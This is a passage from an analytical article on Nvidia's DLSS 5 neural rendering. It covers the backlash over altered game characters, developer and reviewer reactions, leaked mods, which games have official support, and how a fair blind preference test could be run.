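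Bethesda soon sounded more cautious. On X, it called the demonstration "a very early look" and said that its art teams would further adjust the lighting and the final effect. VGC's *'This will all be under our artists' control'* reports that Bethesda also promised that its artists would control DLSS 5 and that it would be "totally optional for players". The reply suggests that the artists had not finished the version Nvidia showed, which makes it harder to defend those pictures as the studio's own vision. According to Kotaku, the reply only made people angrier. One person answered that Bethesda could improve its games by letting its artists do their jobs.

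Capcom never publicly defended Grace's new face. In May, Masato Kumazawa, the producer of *Requiem*, told Eurogamer that he saw the anger as a good sign because it showed that the team had "got the design right" in the first place. VGC reported that he could not comment on how involved the team had been in the demonstration. His remarks were closer to the critics' view than to Takeuchi's, though he did not criticise DLSS 5.

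### Who knew before the reveal

In *NVIDIA CEO Says Gamers Are 'Completely Wrong' About DLSS 5*, Henderson reported for the news site Insider Gaming that developers at Capcom and Ubisoft had known nothing about DLSS 5 beforehand. "We found out at the same time as the public," one Ubisoft developer said. Capcom staff were especially shocked because they considered the company strongly opposed to AI, and some feared that the partnership would change that.

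All of Henderson's sources are anonymous. PC Gamer's *Capcom and Ubisoft developers surprised by DLSS 5 announcement* noted that nobody knew which department the Ubisoft developer worked in or how widespread the secrecy was, and that a company of Ubisoft's size could hardly brief everyone on a partner's secret product. Executives at both companies knew, since they had supplied statements. Henderson's report is therefore credible evidence that some staff were surprised, but not that the studios were. It also doesn't show whether any of the artists who designed Grace had approved her new version, which matters most to the argument about intent.

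A week after the reveal, Capcom published a summary of an investor briefing in which it had said it would not put AI-generated assets in its games, but would use AI to make development more efficient. PC Gamer's *Capcom says it 'will not implement assets generated by AI'* dates the briefing to February, before the reveal, so the statement was not a response to the backlash. DLSS 5 doesn't strictly break Capcom's policy, because it changes the picture on the player's computer and adds no assets to the game, but that may not reassure players who dislike AI images.

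### Developers outside the partnership

Kotaku wrote that every developer it had spoken to hated DLSS 5, including those who did not want to appear in the article. Kotaku chose whom to ask, and its coverage was openly hostile to the technology, so these responses may not represent the industry. They still show that some developers shared players' dislike of it.

Some of the criticism was technical. Steve Karolewics, a rendering engineer at the studio Respawn, said that DLSS 5 looked like "an overbearing contrast, sharpness, and airbrush filter". David Szymanski, who made the shooter *Dusk*, told PCGamesN that the lighting and contrast in Nvidia's video looked bad even apart from any concerns about intent and AI.

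Denis Dyack, known for the horror game *Eternal Darkness*, wanted Nvidia to start over. He told OnMSFT that the technology fundamentally changes a game's art direction and that big studios already struggled to justify what their games cost to make.

JP Kellams, another veteran developer, took the opposite view, arguing that players would have loved the same pictures if Nvidia had presented them as the graphics of a new generation of hardware and had not mentioned AI (Palumbo, 2026). That is plausible for the 37 per cent of PC Gamer's voters who said that looks would make no difference to them. It does not explain the reaction of Karolewics or Szymanski, who disliked the pictures themselves, or of Wilde, who was comparing two versions of Grace's face, which would not have been possible with a new console game.

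### The people who were impressed

Most of the praise came from people who had seen DLSS 5 running. Kampman wrote that the characters in Zorah went from "a good video game" to "incredibly lifelike". DLSS 5 also improved scenery and shadows, which hardly anyone had complained about. In *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, it added a robe's missing shadow to a crouching character's leg, and in *Oblivion Remastered* it improved the reflections on water and the dark spaces under wooden docks. Kampman had doubts about *Oblivion*'s exaggerated faces and warned that careless use could clash with a game's creative direction, but was still "excited and cautiously optimistic".

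Digital Foundry's first video was more enthusiastic. Its founder, Richard Leadbetter, switched between the two versions of Grace, asked viewers which they would rather play, and called the answer a bit of a no-brainer. His colleague Oliver Mackenzie warned in the same video that the changes to Grace's face would probably be the most controversial. Kotaku noted that the clips that spread on social media left out most of the video's caveats.

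Both men received death threats, which Leadbetter called "completely unacceptable", according to RedShark News. In a follow-up video, Leadbetter said the team had gone straight from the demonstrations to recording and should have taken more time, partly to talk to colleagues. He apologised for the haste but did not withdraw his view that DLSS 5 was an important step for graphics. Battaglia's criticisms of Grace's face come from the same video.

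Kampman's report and the online reaction may differ partly because reporters and players saw different things. Reporters at GTC could look around whole scenes and switch the effect on and off, while most players saw short clips and a few close-ups of faces. But the reporters' view was not neutral either, because Nvidia had chosen and set up the demonstrations.

### From July to the leak

Nvidia responded to the critics mainly by showing the new sliders, models and masks at SIGGRAPH in July. TechSpot's *Nvidia is giving developers more control over DLSS 5* (2026) linked them in its headline to the accusations of "AI slop". The tools gave studios more ways to protect a face, but players could not yet try them, and TechRadar's *I had so much hope for DLSS in the early days* reported that hatred among gamers remained strong.

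Players first tried DLSS 5 in late August, through files leaked from *NBA 2K27*. TechRadar's *Nvidia DLSS 5 leak sparks major turnaround among PC gamers* reported signs that opinion was changing and quoted one description of DLSS 5 as an "insanely huge graphical update". Greenbaum (2026), in *Nvidia DLSS 5 Has Leaked, And It's Even Worse Than You Think*, reported that week that people who had tried it found the picture clearly worse and the game slower. Both articles relied on comments from people keen enough to install leaked software, so "major turnaround" was premature.

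## What testers and players found after release

Reviewers of *NBA 2K27*, the first finished game with DLSS 5, mostly agreed that DLSS 5 made skin and shadows look more real and improved close-ups far more than ordinary play. They disagreed about whether this was worth the lost speed.

### *NBA 2K27* in close-up and in play

| Reviewer | How they compared | Close-ups | During a match |
|---|---|---|---|
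| Andermahr | Videos and screenshots | Faces gain the most | Fairly small differences |
| DSOGaming | Screenshots from replays and gameplay cameras, on an RTX 5090 | Players no longer look plastic | Mainly a better crowd |
| Engadget | A few hours of play at 4K, on an RTX 5090 | More texture on faces and arms, slightly better shadows | No major benefit |

Close-ups gain more from DLSS 5 than wider shots, mainly because people are bigger in them. If a basketball player fills a seventh of the height of a 4K screen during a match, the player is about 310 pixels tall and the head about 40. That is too small to show pores or single hairs, so turning the effect up would not help much at that distance. In a replay where the head fills half the height of the screen, it covers more than 700 times as many pixels. Nvidia's marketing emphasizes close-ups. In its *NBA2K27 DLSS 5 Poster Challenge*, Nvidia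 invites players to make posters from the game with DLSS 5 on.

Engadget and DSOGaming both thought the in-game players looked like plastic with DLSS 5 off. Engadget saw this even with Nvidia's other graphics features turned up. In this game, at least, the skin still needed help from DLSS 5. A path-traced game might need less help, but DSOGaming was still waiting to see one.

The reviewers wrote less about hair. Tom's Guide's *I wanted to hate Nvidia’s DLSS 5 ‘AI filter’* praised the sharper definition of hair, along with the deeper contrast and more realistic light. NVIDIA pointed to the lighting of Jayson Tatum's facial hair. Engadget did not mention hair among the improvements, so the change is probably easy to miss.

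DSOGaming and Engadget disagreed most about the crowd. DSOGaming thought the spectators looked flat and old-fashioned without DLSS 5, and said their appearance improved more than anything else during play. Engadget found the light on the distant crowd only "a tad more nuanced". They may have disagreed because the spectators were larger in DSOGaming's pictures. DSOGaming used medium and close gameplay cameras, while Engadget was describing the overhead view.

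Andermahr found no graphical errors. His test included videos, so he could have spotted flicker. But *NBA 2K27* is probably an easy game for DLSS 5. An arena has bright, steady light and no fog or dark corridors, so the network has less to infer.

Engadget wondered whether 2K had left the characters "a bit undercooked" to make its partner's technology look good, but offered no evidence. DSOGaming's account suggests a more ordinary explanation: poor lighting was already one of the biggest problems in recent NBA 2K games. Making the characters worse on purpose would also have made the game look worse for console players.

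Reviewers differed more in their verdicts than in what they observed. Andermahr called the result a big visual leap and probably the future. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Tested*, Killian (2026) called the photorealism "incredible" after a few hours of testing but warned that the technology was at an early stage. DSOGaming thought DLSS 5 made *NBA 2K27* the best-looking sports game on any platform. Engadget saw many of the same improvements but did not prefer the game with DLSS 5 on, partly because its graphics card's power draw rose from about 400 watts to 525. In *Un tour sur les parquets*, on the French site Clubic, Nerces (2026) thought this first version raised questions about how DLSS 5 would suit other visual styles.

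DSOGaming advised players to turn on DLSS 5 if their PC had performance to spare, and to skip it if the game already struggled to reach 40 frames per second.

### Toned down since March

TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* argued on 1 September that Nvidia had "seriously toned down" DLSS 5, but TechSpot had not yet been able to test the game and was relying on Nvidia's own material. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's DLSS 5 hands-on tests* reports that the March demonstration used the effect at its maximum, and that the finished version looked much cleaner in previews at Gamescom, the August games fair in Cologne. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I played NBA 2K27 with Nvidia's DLSS 5 at Gamescom* was "genuinely impressed" but still had one worry.

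Nvidia or the studio could have weakened the effect by turning down the sliders, masking the faces or using a different model. The mods suggest that the settings were a large part of the reason for the weaker effect. They used a file that came with *NBA 2K27*, and DSOGaming found the official effect weaker than in most of the mods. If the file held much the same network as the released version, that network could still change a picture drastically when the settings allowed it. The faster model in October made little difference to the image, according to TechSpot.

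*Hogwarts Legacy* is a better guide than *NBA 2K27* to what changed after March, because reporters saw it in March and players got it in November, whereas Nvidia did not show *NBA 2K27* in March. Shrout had called the improvements across the March demonstrations "Not incremental. Significant." Jeff Kampman of Tom's Hardware had singled out the rim of light around the students' hair. In November, Creative Bloq's *Nvidia DLSS 5 in Hogwarts Legacy looks surprisingly subtle* found little sign of the new characters that people had feared. One viewer of the launch trailer joked that it compared "Before vs Before". Tagliaferri's *Nvidia porta il DLSS 5 in Hogwarts Legacy con un nuovo modello* had reported that some people could hardly see a difference when Nvidia announced the update in October.

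The comments on the trailer probably understate the effect. YouTube's compression removes a lot of fine detail, which is much of what DLSS 5 adds. DSOGaming similarly told readers to view its screenshots on a monitor because the differences could look minimal on a phone.

The weaker effect answers the complaint that DLSS 5 gives characters new faces. Engadget wrote that *NBA 2K27* "thankfully doesn't go overboard", and DSOGaming wrote that DLSS 5 didn't alter the game's artistic vision. But a weaker effect can't satisfy people who object to any generative AI in games.

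If a studio sets one slider to half strength for the whole frame, it halves the unwanted shadow under a character's lip, but also the welcome one under a coffee maker. Masks let a studio treat the two differently. *Hogwarts Legacy* may use masks this way, since Nvidia says the aim there was to "boost environmental uplift while preserving character identity".

The slowdown is harder to avoid. The network presumably takes as long to run at half strength as at full strength, so players lose as much speed for a smaller improvement. A commenter quoted by Creative Bloq complained of "fps loss with basically little difference in image quality". Limiting the strength makes sense in *NBA 2K27*, because fans would notice a wrong face immediately, but there is less reason to do so for the walls and corridors of a fictional castle.

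### Leaked files and unofficial mods

*NBA 2K27* opened to early buyers on 26 August. According to Andermahr, modders almost immediately found the DLSS 5 DLL (a file of code that Windows loads when a program needs it) in the game. They also found a way to use it in other games, so the public could try DLSS 5 in the action game *Control* before it worked in *NBA 2K27* itself.

The mods came so quickly because a mod can intercept the data that a game already sends to Super Resolution and pass it to the new network. People used two existing modding tools for this, RenoDX and OptiScaler, according to TechSpot. By 7 September, mods had added DLSS 5 to hundreds of games, according to Tom's Guide's *I tested DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 on a mid-range gaming laptop*. Modders also got DLSS 5 running on cards as old as the RTX 20 series.

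TechSpot noted in October that one app applied DLSS 5 to the whole Windows desktop. A desktop has no game engine to supply motion vectors, so such an app has to estimate them from the picture or work without them.

Opinions of the results varied widely. Engadget called some of the images from *Control* and *Final Fantasy VII Remake* "horrific", while TechSpot found many of the mods impressive. Tom's Guide liked DLSS 5 in photorealistic games and found it weird in stylized ones.

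Readers commenting on ComputerBase's *DLL aus NBA 2K27* disagreed about the same mod for *Control*. One preferred the new skin to the perfectly smooth skin that people now consider normal, perhaps because of influencers' heavily filtered pictures. Another thought the added detail made the result more realistic, but also that it clearly looked like AI. A third found it odd that the hair was still a "polygon hill". DLSS 5 can't change the shape of the hair, and a crude hairstyle stands out more next to realistic skin.

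These mods are weak evidence about official versions. GamesRadar+'s *Official DLSS 5 support arrives in more games* describes a mod as applying the effect "as a blanket over the artwork". A modder usually has no masks from the game engine, so a character's face gets the same treatment as the wall behind it. The modder might also give the network colours in the wrong format, a mistake Gaijin had to avoid in *War Thunder*, or run the network after the game has drawn its text and gauges. A mod may therefore look bad because of how it was made, or look good because it uses a stronger effect than the game's artists would approve.

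The mods people see online aren't typical either, because strange pictures attract attention. Kirill Stupin, the art director of *War Thunder*, blamed the bad reaction to DLSS 5 on fans who used "ridiculous" settings to distort a game's style for views, according to PlayGround.ru's *Арт-директор War Thunder связал споры вокруг DLSS 5 с фанатскими модами*. Some modders probably did this, but they can't have caused the original backlash, which began in March over pictures Nvidia had chosen, more than five months before anyone could make a mod.

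The number of mods shows that some players wanted to try DLSS 5 badly enough to install leaked software, but not how many of them liked it, since people also install mods out of curiosity or to mock the results. It is also consistent with the spring polls. In PC Gamer's poll, 10 per cent of voters were already convinced, and a tenth of the people who follow graphics cards could post a great many clips on social media.

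GamesRadar+ noted that, by November, most of the discussion since the release had been about frame rates and surprisingly little about altered faces.

### Which games have official support

Nvidia had named fifteen games for DLSS 5 in March, but for two months after the release, *NBA 2K27* was the only game with official support. On 13 October, Nvidia announced support for *Hogwarts Legacy* and the martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet*. Both were scheduled for November, as was *War Thunder*.

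| Game | Official DLSS 5 support | Publisher among the March partners? |
|---|---|---|
| *NBA 2K27* | 3 September | No |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 5 November | Yes (Warner Bros. Games) |
| *War Thunder* | By 12 November | No |
| *Where Winds Meet* | Scheduled for 23 November in the US and 24 November elsewhere | Yes (NetEase) |

Two of these four games come from companies that Nvidia did not mention in March. Of the five listed games that Nvidia demonstrated that month, four were missing from the November schedule: *Resident Evil Requiem*, *Starfield*, *Assassin's Creed Shadows* and *Oblivion Remastered*. In September, Killian still counted all of them among the promised games.

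This is a slow start for a feature that Nvidia called the GPT moment for graphics, although studios had a good reason to wait for the faster model. It also leaves the biggest argument from March unsettled, because players can't judge what Capcom's artists would do with Grace's face until the company releases an official version for *Requiem*.

*War Thunder* is free to play (Słomski, 2026, *DLSS 5 już w darmowym War Thunder. Teraz działa 10 razy szybciej*), so anyone with a supported card can try DLSS 5 without buying a game. The game is about tanks, aircraft and ships, so it also avoids most of the trouble with faces.

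Stupin told Wccftech that DLSS 5 produced "exactly the picture we wanted", according to PlayGround.ru's *Арт-директор War Thunder объяснил, почему Gaijin внедрила DLSS 5*. An art director is unlikely to criticise a feature the studio has just released, but the remark is better evidence of artistic approval than the executives' statements in March because it comes from the person responsible for the game's look and concerns a finished version.

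### How to find out what players prefer

Players can press F9 in *NBA 2K27* to switch DLSS 5 on and off, which is a good way to see what it does but a poor test of which version they prefer. They know which version is on, and many have already taken a side after months of argument about AI. Even if a friend secretly pressed the key, the drop in frame rate could reveal that DLSS 5 was on.

A fair test would hide these clues. The organisers could cap both versions at 60 frames per second, on a card fast enough to hold that rate with DLSS 5 on, and delay the plain version by the few milliseconds that the network takes. Players would then try both in random order, without being told that one used AI. Close-ups should appear only as often as in a normal match, because a test made up of replays would favour DLSS 5.

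The organisers should ask which version looks more real and, separately, which one people would rather play. The answers can differ, as they did for the ComputerBase reader who found *Control* more realistic with DLSS 5 but disliked the result. The organisers could also include a third version with only a little extra contrast and sharpening, the kind of filter Steve Karolewics of Respawn had compared DLSS 5 to. If players liked that version just as much, the neural network's extra computation would be hard to justify.

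The test would need a fair number of people. If n people each choose one version and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the 95 per cent margin of error is about:

margin = 0.98/√n

With 100 people, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 58 to 42 split could easily be luck. With 400 people, the margin is about 5 points, and the same split would be convincing.

A much smaller test could settle whether the change in *Hogwarts Legacy* is almost invisible. The organisers would show someone both versions, then repeatedly show one or the other without a label and ask which it was. Someone who was only guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 right about 2 per cent of the time.

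A first round at equal frame rates would show whether people prefer the picture with DLSS 5, but at home they also lose speed when they turn it on. A second round should therefore let each version run as fast as the card allows, since someone could reasonably prefer the DLSS 5 picture but turn it off to get a higher frame rate.

Website polls are much weaker evidence. The online shop Galaxus published labelled stills from the March demonstration in its magazine and asked readers which version they preferred. Labels let people vote against AI without looking closely at the picture, and stills hide any flicker. The writer had also just told readers that "Grace also no longer looks like Grace", which may have influenced the vote. In spring, PC Gamer and TechPowerUp polled their readers mainly on the idea of DLSS 5, months before those readers could play a game with it.
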